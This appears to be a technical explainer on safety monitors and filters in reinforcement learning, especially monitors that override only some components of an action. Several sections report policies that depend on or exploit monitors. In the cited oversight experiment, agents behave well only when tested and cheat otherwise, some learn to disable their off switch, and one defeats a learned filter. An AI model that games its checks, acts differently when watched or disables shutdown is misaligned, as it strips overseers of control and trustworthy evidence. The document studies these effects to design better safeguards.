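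Engineers could instead leave the replaced component out of the update by multiplying $g_i$ by $1 - m_i$, where $m_i$ is the component's mask entry. If the mask depends only on the state, this removes the random drift without discarding anything useful, though the component still learns nothing. If the mask depends on the proposal, the multiplication also removes the signal that steers the policy away from the limit.

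### What happened when researchers removed the monitor

Between 2022 and 2024, three groups trained policies with a monitor active and then tested them without it. Their monitors corrected or restricted whole actions, so the results show how policies come to depend on a monitor in general, but don't isolate the effect of replacing single components of an action.

The study by Hamilton and colleagues was the largest, with 880 trained agents. Besides the pendulum, it included a simulated spacecraft that had to reach a docking zone slowly enough to avoid a crash. A monitor enforced a speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft got closer. Each setup had ten training runs, and the researchers tested each final policy 100 times with the monitor and 100 times without. These are the shares of successful dockings for PPO, with a monitor that simulated its backup controller and took over completely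 when necessary:

| Task | Penalty for overrides | Monitor on | Monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The penalty prevented dependence in three dimensions but only reduced it in two. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that training with a monitor always carries a risk of dependence and that whether a particular agent becomes dependent is partly a matter of chance. They used small, fixed penalties and left the effect of larger ones to future work.

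Agents can also depend on the monitor without their success rates showing it. Agents trained without a penalty, with a monitor that used a precomputed safe set, docked in two dimensions 85% of the time with the monitor on and 83% with it off. But the monitor had been in control for about 69% of the steps, and without it the spacecraft broke the safety limits in about 67% of steps. Agents trained with the penalty needed about one override per docking attempt and docked 89% of the time without the monitor.

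Agents trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty broke the limits in about half their steps, so the monitor wasn't the only reason for the speeding. Neither these agents nor those trained with only the monitor lost any reward for speeding during training. The monitor alone prevented the consequences of speeding without giving the agents a reason to slow down, which the penalty did.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield in a two-player version of the game Snake. The shield predicted the chance of a collision over the next several moves and removed risky options before the policy chose. They trained one agent without a shield and three with one, then had each play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. With the shield on, each of the four agents won between 906 and 925 games. Without it, the agent trained unshielded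 won 870, while the agent trained with an ordinary shield won 698.

The other two agents received a penalty of 100 for every option that the shield blocked. They won 776 and 741 games without the shield, so the penalties helped but didn't make up for not having experienced crashes. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties came too early. The shield blocked moves that might lead to a collision several steps later, and the agents had trouble connecting those moves with the danger. The report gives only one result per agent, so retraining might change the gaps.

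Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, varied the size of the penalty. They used PPO to train a simulated drone to fly a figure eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. A filter replaced unsafe rotor commands with the closest safe ones, and the penalty was the squared size of the correction times a weight. The table shows returns, out of a maximum of 250, averaged over five training runs and 100 starting points.

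| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter and no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with the highest return behind the filter was almost useless without it. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 removed nearly all of that dependence and lowered the filtered return by less than 2%. This result fits the calculation above, in which a penalty based on distance gives a clear signal even for very unsafe proposals, but the experiment didn't test that explanation directly.

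Policies with equal returns are not necessarily equally safe. Without the filter, every policy sometimes broke its limits, although larger weights led to fewer violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter on.

Training with the filter still had clear benefits. The drone broke its limits in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% when the policy was trained with no filter or penalty. It also needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, though each step took five times as long to compute.

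### The separation theorem

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, from October 2025, shows that a perfect filter does not limit how good a policy can become, although engineers have often assumed that filters do. It also shows that training behind a perfect filter is always safe, and that a learning algorithm that converges without the filter also converges with it.

A perfect filter must make every executed action safe and leave safe proposals unchanged. The filter, the machine's behavior and the rewards must not change over time. Rewards must also be bounded, and every training episode must start inside the safe set.

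The argument that such a filter doesn't lower the best achievable return is short. If $\phi(s, a)$ is the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes $a$, the best achievable return $V$ satisfies

$$V(s) = \sup_{a}\Big\{R\big(s, \phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the supremum, the highest value that can be approached, covers every possible proposal. As the proposal varies, the executed action takes every safe value and no unsafe one, because the filter lets each safe action through and never produces anything else. The equation is therefore the same as the one for the best safe policy. It has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, so the two returns are equal.

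In two simulated driving tasks, policies trained with SAC behind a filter matched or beat those trained without one. One filter simulated a fallback maneuver before allowing each action, and no safety violations occurred with it in five training runs per task. Stopping was always safe for these cars, which made this filter much easier to build than one for a car on a busy highway. A second filter, using a learned estimate of danger, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

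The theorem describes the best policy that exists with the filter in place, and its convergence result applies only to algorithms that already have a convergence guarantee. A gradient-based method can still get stuck where the policy's proposals are far beyond the limit and the learning signal has nearly vanished.

The requirement that the filter stay fixed excludes some recent designs. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that learns the probabilities of different outcomes while the policy trains. If a cautious shield estimates that an action has a 10% to 30% chance of leading to an unsafe state, and the application's limit is 20%, it blocks the action at first but may allow it after more data narrow the range. The best policy under the early shield may then no longer be the best.

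A monitor with a latch can still meet this requirement if the policy receives an override flag showing whether the latch is set. Alshiekh and colleagues make a similar assumption in their argument for convergence, which also requires a fixed rule for choosing replacement actions.

### Filtering only some components

A filter that changes only some components of an action can still be perfect if it chooses the replacements to fit the components it keeps. In the lane-change example, the car can safely change lanes while accelerating or stay behind the truck while braking. A filter that controls only the acceleration could accelerate when the policy proposes a lane change and brake when it proposes staying in the lane. Both safe plans remain available, so the filter does not reduce the achievable return.

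A filter that always substitutes braking fails the first requirement, because braking causes a collision when the policy proposes a lane change with too little acceleration. The requirement also fails if no acceleration is safe with the proposed steering. In that case, the filter must also be able to change the steering.

A monitor that replaces a component regardless of its proposed value usually fails the second requirement, because it overrides safe proposals as well as unsafe ones. The proof still gives a weaker result for any fixed filter: the best achievable return equals the best return from the actions the filter can output. Suppose changing lanes while accelerating is worth 10 and staying behind the truck is worth 6. If the monitor brakes whenever the truck is within 30 meters, the only safe action left is staying behind it. The policy loses 4 in achievable return. It also gets no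 useful training signal for acceleration, because the acceleration it proposes never affects the outcome.

The theorem therefore doesn't apply to most cases in which a replaced component gets no gradient. A perfect filter leaves some connection between the proposal and the result unless only one value is safe. Engineers can preserve that connection by having the monitor check the proposed acceleration and steering together and replace the acceleration only if the pair is unsafe.

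### When the filter is later removed

The theorem's guarantee applies to a policy and its filter together, so it no longer holds when engineers remove the filter. Suppose the best safe acceleration near an obstacle is −4, and the filter replaces unsafe values with −4. With the filter, a policy that proposes −4 and one that proposes 3 earn the same optimal return. Without it, the first policy brakes the car and the second speeds it up. The drone trained with a weight of 1 shows how large this difference can be in practice.

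A partial override can also end for only one component, for example when a fault disables the monitor's control of the brakes but not its limits on steering. A policy that copes with losing the whole monitor in one simulated test might still fail here, because the monitor would be correcting steering that the policy chose for a different speed. Engineers can check for this in simulation by switching off each component's override separately, recording safety violations as well as return, and starting some tests in the states where the monitor intervened most often during training.

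## How a policy can avoid or exploit a monitor

A policy that trains with a monitor can respond to it in four ways. Suppose the monitor brakes whenever a car gets too close to the vehicle ahead, and leaves the steering to the policy. The policy may ignore the monitor and propose the same actions as it would without one. It may avoid situations in which the monitor acts, for example by choosing emptier roads. It may shape its proposals so that the monitor doesn't trigger, by keeping the gap just above the limit. Or it may drive up fast and rely on the monitor to brake. None of these responses requires an intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever behavior leads to a higher return.

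Engineers often want shaping, since a policy that keeps a safe gap doesn't need the monitor. Shaping becomes dangerous when the monitor's measure of danger leaves out a hazard. If the monitor checks only the gap ahead, the policy can satisfy the check by swerving into the next lane, whether or not there is room. Learned monitors can miss hazards in less obvious ways. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

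### Modified-action decision processes

Researchers usually model reinforcement learning as a *Markov decision process*, in which the machine carries out whatever action the policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt extend this to a *modified-action* Markov decision process, which consists of

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P_S, P_A, R, \gamma)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the possible states and actions, $P_S$ gives the probability of each next state, $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The new part is $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the machine executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. Without a monitor, this equals $\pi(a \mid s)$, the policy's probability of choosing $a$.

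A partial override fits easily into this model. If the monitor always replaces the acceleration with the fallback's value $f_2$ and keeps the steering $a_1$, then

$$P_A\big((a_1, f_2) \mid \pi, s\big) = \sum_{a_2} \pi(a_1, a_2 \mid s)$$

Say the policy steers left and speeds up with probability 0.3, steers left at a steady speed with probability 0.2, and goes straight and speeds up with probability 0.5. If the monitor always brakes, the car still steers left half the time and goes straight the other half.

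Because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers supervisors that do more than check the current proposal. A supervisor might test the policy in other situations before letting it act, or inspect its neural network. The model also covers unwanted changes to actions, such as those caused by a damaged motor.

### How the training objective creates incentives

Many algorithms learn a function $Q(s, a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate toward

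$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action there. The algorithms differ in how they choose $a'$. *Q-learning* uses the action with the highest estimate. *Sarsa* uses the next action, which is ambiguous once a monitor can change it. Langlois and Everitt therefore distinguish *Virtual Sarsa*, which samples $a'$ from the policy, from *Empirical Sarsa*, which uses the action that the machine executed. Without a monitor, all of these lead to the same optimal policy.

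With a monitor, Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa can lead to different policies. Suppose a car must choose between two roads. On one, the policy's preferred action at the next junction is worth 10, but the monitor nearly always replaces it with an action worth 2. The other road has no monitor, and the best action there is worth 6. After enough training, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa value the monitored road at 10, so the car takes it. Empirical Sarsa values that road at about 2, so the car takes the other one.

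Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides only in later steps. If the car reaches the monitored junction, the policy still proposes its preferred action, because it chooses as if the monitor would not override its choice. *Evolution strategies* also account for overrides of the current action. They try many variations of a whole policy and favor those that earn the most, so they can adapt to the monitor in any way that raises the return.

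| Training objective | Algorithm | Incentive to avoid states where the monitor acts | Incentive to shape proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest observed return | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Value of the best next action | Q-learning | No | No |
| Value of the policy's next action | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Value of the executed next action | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

These results assume that training records the executed action. If training records the proposed action instead, the monitor becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning adapts to it. The convergence proofs also assume that the algorithm stores a separate estimate for every state and action, which a neural network doesn't do.

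The results may still explain some behavior of larger systems. SAC, the off-policy method from the pendulum experiments, samples the next action from its current policy, much as Virtual Sarsa does. When Hamilton and colleagues trained SAC on executed actions, it performed equally well with and without the monitor, as we would expect if the policy had learned to ignore the monitor.

### An experiment with oversight

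Langlois and Everitt trained each of the four algorithms 100 times on a small task with an imperfect supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a job in a simulation or in reality. The real job is worth two points more than the simulated one, and a flaw in the reward gives the agent one extra point for cheating in either. Before the agent does the real job, the supervisor tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent loses three points.

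Each algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real job and tried to cheat everywhere, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and cheated there, where nothing prevented it. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest return, which did the simulated job without cheating and cheated on the real one.

According to Langlois and Everitt, the agents that earned the least reward were arguably the best ones to have, because their open cheating alerts the supervisor to the flaw. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a policy that behaves well only when tested. But the task has only three states and the supervisor replaces the whole action, so the results don't indicate how often this would happen in a car or robot.

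Ignoring overrides isn't always desirable either. In another test, an agent could disable its own off switch on the way to a goal. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable it. But when the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which random actions often replaced its own, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it and the other two avoided it. An algorithm that ignores a monitor's corrections also ignores damage to its own controls, unless engineers record the two differently.

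### Safe interruptibility

The idea of training an agent to ignore overrides comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut down the robot outside and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider carrying boxes more important.

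Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning the policy that would be best without interruptions. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa gains it with a small change to its update, which then uses an action sampled from the agent's own policy even when an interruption forced a different one. Langlois and Everitt later generalized this analysis to overrides that depend on the policy.

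Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every algorithm could easily be given this property, and doubted it for methods that search directly for a good policy. The oversight experiment gives some reason for that doubt, because it used one such method, evolution strategies, which adapted completely to the supervisor.

A policy under a safety monitor sometimes shouldn't act as if it will never be interrupted again. When a monitor prevents a crash, it corrects a bad plan, unlike a person who interrupts a robot's good plan by carrying it in from the rain. If the reward doesn't count the crash, a policy that ignores the monitor will keep proposing the action that would cause it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* cites earlier findings that a policy unaware of its filter may trigger it repeatedly, making the machine oscillate.

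### Why a reliable monitor undermines the proof

The proof that a monitor doesn't change what Q-learning learns assumes that the machine executes every action in every state infinitely often. A reliable monitor prevents this because it never lets the machine carry out a dangerous action. Random exploration by the policy won't provide the missing experience if the monitor replaces the dangerous actions the policy proposes.

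Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to let the monitor skip some interventions. In one version of their scheme, it skips with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state. By the 10,000th visit the probability has fallen to 1%, but a monitor that should have intervened on every visit would have skipped nearly 200 times. Replacing the 1 in the numerator with a smaller constant would reduce that number but slow down the learning. Skipping interventions is acceptable in a simulator, or for a robot that would only bump into a cushion, but not for a car approaching a pedestrian.

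A partial override leaves a gap in the data for only some components of the action. If the monitor always brakes near an obstacle, Q-learning can find the steering that works best with that braking, but its estimates for every other acceleration stay at the arbitrary values engineers chose before training. The policy keeps proposing untested accelerations if those values are too high, and copies the monitor's braking if they are too low.

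### Braking as a free service

A policy can also learn to rely on an override because doing so earns more reward. Suppose a trip earns 10 points and the car must brake once along the way. If the policy brakes early, the penalty for lost time and comfort is 3 points. If it doesn't, the monitor brakes late and hard while the policy keeps steering, and the penalty is 5 points. The better choice depends on whether the reward subtracts the penalty for the braking the policy proposed or for the braking the car carried out.

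| How the reward charges for braking | Policy brakes early | Policy leaves it to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| On proposed actions | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 |
| On executed actions | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| On proposed actions, plus 4 per intervention | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

If the reward penalizes only the braking that the policy proposes, the monitor's braking carries no penalty, so the policy learns never to brake. Engineers could easily make this mistake, for example by computing a comfort penalty from the policy's output. A penalty of more than 3 per intervention restores early braking. Penalizing executed braking instead solves the problem without an intervention penalty. The separation theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* also assumes a reward that depends on the action that leaves the filter.

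A policy gains more from this kind of reliance under partial overrides than under full takeovers. A full takeover that stops the car on the shoulder ends the trip, so the policy loses the 10 points. When the monitor replaces only the braking, the policy keeps steering toward its destination and still earns them.

The loss of safety can be large even if the monitor works well. Suppose the policy and the monitor would each miss one emergency in 100, independently. Both would then miss only one in 10,000. If the policy stops braking and leaves every emergency to the monitor, the car crashes in one out of 100. Training may not correct this even if it includes the crashes. If a crash subtracts 100 points, the risk lowers the average return from 10 to 9, which is still more than the 7 for braking early.

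If the policy is penalized for the actions the car executes, it can no longer avoid the braking penalty by letting the monitor brake, but it may still get more reward by doing so. Suppose the monitor brakes better than the policy and its braking incurs a penalty of 2. The policy then gets a reward of 8 if it leaves braking to the monitor and 7 if it brakes itself. Relying on the monitor is the better choice in terms of reward, but it leaves the car with one layer of protection instead of two.

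A policy may also trigger its monitor often without benefiting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes *action aliasing*, in which a projection maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action, so training doesn't favor the less unsafe ones. Frequent overrides are therefore weak evidence of exploitation. Engineers would have to find out whether the policy triggers the monitor less often when doing so no longer benefits it.

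### Shifting risk to another component

When a monitor limits one component of an action, the policy can gain by taking more risk with another. Suppose a policy loses 1 point for every second of travel, and a monitor controls the car's speed but not its steering. Cutting across the inside of a bend shortens the car's path by 10 meters but brings it close to oncoming traffic, a risk that lowers the policy's score by 0.8 points on average. At 20 meters per second, the shortcut saves half a second, or 0.5 points, which is too little to justify the risk. If the monitor limits the car to 10 meters per second, the shortcut saves a full second, or 1 point, and the policy learns to take it.

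The speed limit has doubled the value of a shorter path without changing the steering. The car may still be safer overall, because a collision at half the speed is less severe and an oncoming driver has more time to react. But an engineer who measured only speeding would record a complete success and miss the new danger.

Penalizing a policy for interventions can also shift risk to places the monitor doesn't check. If the monitor checks only the gap ahead, a policy can avoid the penalty by swerving into a small gap in the next lane, even when braking gently would be safer. The monitor's log would show fewer interventions but would not include near misses with cars in the next lane.

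The remedy is for the monitor to check the whole action, including the components it never replaces. In the bend, the monitor would need a limit on how close the car may come to the oncoming lane. Engineers can't list every such limit in advance, so they also need to compare complete safety records with and without the monitor, including the types of collision it wasn't built to prevent.

### How drivers adapt to safety equipment

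Researchers have long debated whether people shift risk in this way. In *risk compensation*, or behavioral adaptation, people respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Anti-lock brakes are a useful test case because they partially override the driver, changing the braking but not the steering.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a study in Munich that randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on driving behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They were testing a prediction of *risk homeostasis theory*, the idea that drivers adjust their behavior to keep their risk at a level they accept. If the theory is right, anti-lock brakes should make no lasting difference to accidents, because they don't change that level.

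The two groups of taxis crashed about equally often, though in different kinds of crashes. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated for the brakes. For example, some paid less attention because they felt safer, and some overestimated how safe the brakes made them in certain conditions. Random assignment rules out the possibility that reckless drivers chose the cars with better brakes.

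The result fits risk compensation, but it has other possible explanations. A car that stops faster gives the driver behind less time to react, so the brakes could prevent some crashes and cause others even if the drivers who had them didn't change their behavior. The study may also have found no overall difference because the brakes helped by less than it could detect.

The British transport research organization TRL offers another explanation for disappointing results with anti-lock brakes. It found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with the brakes, and suggests that many drivers can't benefit from them even when they know how they work. Younger men, for instance, may be physically better able to use them. If so, the problem is the equipment's design, and drivers needn't have taken extra risks. The two explanations call for different remedies. Better training or brakes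 that need less force would help drivers who can't use the equipment, but wouldn't stop others from driving faster.

It is also unclear which features of a safety measure cause people to adapt. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), which compared the two among taxi drivers, noted how little was known about this. One plausible factor is whether drivers notice the equipment in everyday driving. They can feel better brakes whenever they stop hard, but they don't feel an airbag until they crash.

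A learned policy adapts to a monitor only if training rewards the change, not because it feels safer or is used to accepting a certain level of risk. Engineers can therefore control the incentive much more directly than they can with people. But the adaptation may also be much stronger, because a policy can practice millions of trips against the same monitor, and training can pick up a small advantage that a taxi driver would never notice. The Munich study is therefore more useful as an example of how to test for adaptation, using random assignment and counting every kind of crash, than as an estimate of how large the effect will be in a policy.

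### SAILR's intervention penalty

The most direct remedy is to penalize the policy for interventions. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduced an unusually strict version called SAILR. When the policy proposes an action that is riskier than the backup controller's by more than an allowed margin, the backup takes over and keeps the machine safe. In the training data, however, the episode ends at that moment with a reward of −1, so the policy can't gain from anything the backup does afterward.

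Wagener and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can also perform well after engineers remove the monitor. If training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result on the modified task, the policy's return $V^{\hat\pi}$ satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat{\pi}} \le \frac{2}{1 - \gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is any policy chosen for comparison and $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability, with later steps counting for less, that the monitor would have intervened against it. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1 per step, the highest possible return is 100. If the monitor would override the best safe policy with probability 0.001, SAILR loses at most 0.2 points plus $\varepsilon$. If the probability is 0.1, the loss can reach 20. A monitor that intervenes needlessly therefore makes the guarantee much weaker. A separate result limits how much less safe the policy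 can be than the backup.

The proof requires the set of forbidden actions to be *partial*. Wagener and colleagues use this term to mean that in every state where the monitor might intervene, the policy has at least one action that the monitor would allow. Without such an action, the best policy might collect rewards on the way to a state where an intervention is certain, and accept the penalty at the end. This sense of "partial" is unrelated to action components, so a monitor can perform a partial override and still fail the condition, for example by replacing the braking near an obstacle whatever the policy proposes.

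In one experiment, a simulated running robot had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. When the monitor used a simple rule for intervening, the robot never broke the limits during training but consistently broke them once the monitor was removed. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably failed the condition. When the monitor planned several steps ahead, the robot stayed safe even after the monitor was removed.

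SAILR's penalty of −1 also works only if rewards are never negative, which makes continuing always better than being stopped. In the braking example, the policy gets a reward of −3 when it brakes on its own. If the car has to brake near the end of the trip, when fewer than 2 points remain to be earned, the policy scores higher by taking the penalty than by braking. Engineers would need to make the penalty larger or rescale the rewards.

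Ending the episode, as SAILR does, also wastes data when overrides are partial. The policy still steers while the monitor brakes, and it could learn from the outcome how to steer during hard braking. A penalty that lets the episode continue would preserve this data, but it would also let the policy keep earning rewards after the monitor steps in.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

If the penalty for interventions is too small, the policy still gains by relying on the monitor. If it is too large, the policy may avoid places where the monitor acts. Suppose the monitor brakes by mistake on one in four trips through a busy junction, whatever the policy does. With early braking, the direct trip earns 7 before any penalty, while a detour around the junction earns 5. A penalty of 4 per intervention reduces the direct trip's average reward to 6, so the policy still takes it. A penalty of 10 reduces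 the average to 4.5, so the policy takes the detour. A policy that could switch off the monitor would also have a reason to do so.

In experiments, the best weight depended on the task. Markgraf and colleagues penalized the squared size of the correction, with weights from 0.1 to 2, on four simulated tasks. The penalty greatly improved one of their two learning algorithms at balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, but made it slightly worse on a navigation task where the best route runs close to obstacles. Larger weights could also significantly reduce performance on the pendulum.

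Markgraf and colleagues also tried building the projection into the policy itself, so that training adjusts the policy through the correction. The training signal then reflects how the policy's proposals affect the safe action, but it disappears for any change that the projection cancels out. The basic version often failed to converge on the harder tasks. They fixed this by adding a second critic that predicts future corrections and steers the policy away from actions that lead to overrides later. The improved versions matched or beat training with a penalty, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

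Penalizing a policy for the monitor's interventions teaches it to avoid interventions, which is the same as avoiding danger only where the monitor identifies danger correctly. Such a penalty cannot teach the policy to avoid dangers that the monitor fails to detect.

### Other people can exploit a monitor too

Even a policy that behaves well behind its monitor may be vulnerable to someone who has learned how the monitor works. For example, a driver who knows that a robotaxi always brakes when a car cuts in can cut in whenever convenient. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, study this kind of problem in a game between two four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

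The method first trains a safety filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail, and then trains the game-playing policy with that filter always on. In simulation, the resulting policies won more often than those from eight other methods. In the version of the game where both robots have the same goal, they were also the least *exploitable*, meaning they lost the least when their opponent played the best possible strategy against them.

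Wu and colleagues also prove that perfect filters don't make a well-trained policy exploitable. The proof assumes that every player takes only safe actions, which human drivers don't always do. The result supports using the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy can adapt to the way opponents respond to it. It doesn't address whether the policy exploits its own filter.

### How much evidence there is of gaming

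There is almost no direct evidence that policies learn to exploit partial overrides, in which a monitor replaces only some components of an action. Two searches of research from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment showing this, but two searches are too few to establish that none exists. The case for concern therefore depends on the theory of incentives, small experiments with full overrides, and the dependence policies show when researchers remove a monitor after training.

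In one of the most closely related studies, the policy did not learn to rely on the safety filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a policy to plan a drifting car's path, with a filter that corrected the path's curvature. The filter made large corrections early in training and fewer later, as the policy's own proposals became safer and smoother. The paper illustrates this with three training episodes, so it is only an example.

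Studies of monitors seldom check whether the policy is gaming the monitor. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, reports rewards and safety violations. Shielded agents did well on both, while in one task an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule. But in the braking example, a policy that never brakes would also do well on both, because its reward is high and the monitor prevents the violations.

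A direct test would be easy to run in a simulator. Researchers could train policies with a monitor that replaces only the braking, and randomly assign each policy a reward that penalizes either proposed braking or executed braking. They would record what the policy proposed for each component of the action, when the monitor stepped in, and how close the car came to other vehicles on every side. Action aliasing would affect both groups, so if the policies penalized for proposed braking left more braking to the monitor, the likely cause would be that they weren't penalized when the monitor braked for them.
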